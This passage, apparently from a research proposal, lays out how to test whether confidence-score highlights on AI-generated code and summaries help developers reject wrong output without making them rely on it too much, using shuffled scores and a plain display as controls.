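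Researchers should commit to comparing the real and shuffled displays as their main test before collecting data. Real scores are useful if developers accept fewer wrong functions with them than with shuffled scores, without rejecting more right ones or taking much longer. Real scores should also outperform the plain display, since shuffled scores could harm decisions, and real scores could do better than those but still be worse than no scores. If real and shuffled scores improve decisions by the same amount, the color itself makes people more careful, and a tool that needs much less computation would work as well. If both raise acceptance of right and wrong functions alike, the highlights cause overreliance whether or not the scores are faithful.

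A similar trial with summaries would need both wrong summaries and incomplete ones, such as the description of `load_settings` that leaves out the deleted file. Developers would decide whether each summary is safe to publish as documentation. Summaries and generated code need separate results because a reader can quickly check a summary against a short function, while a fault in generated code may appear only when the program runs.
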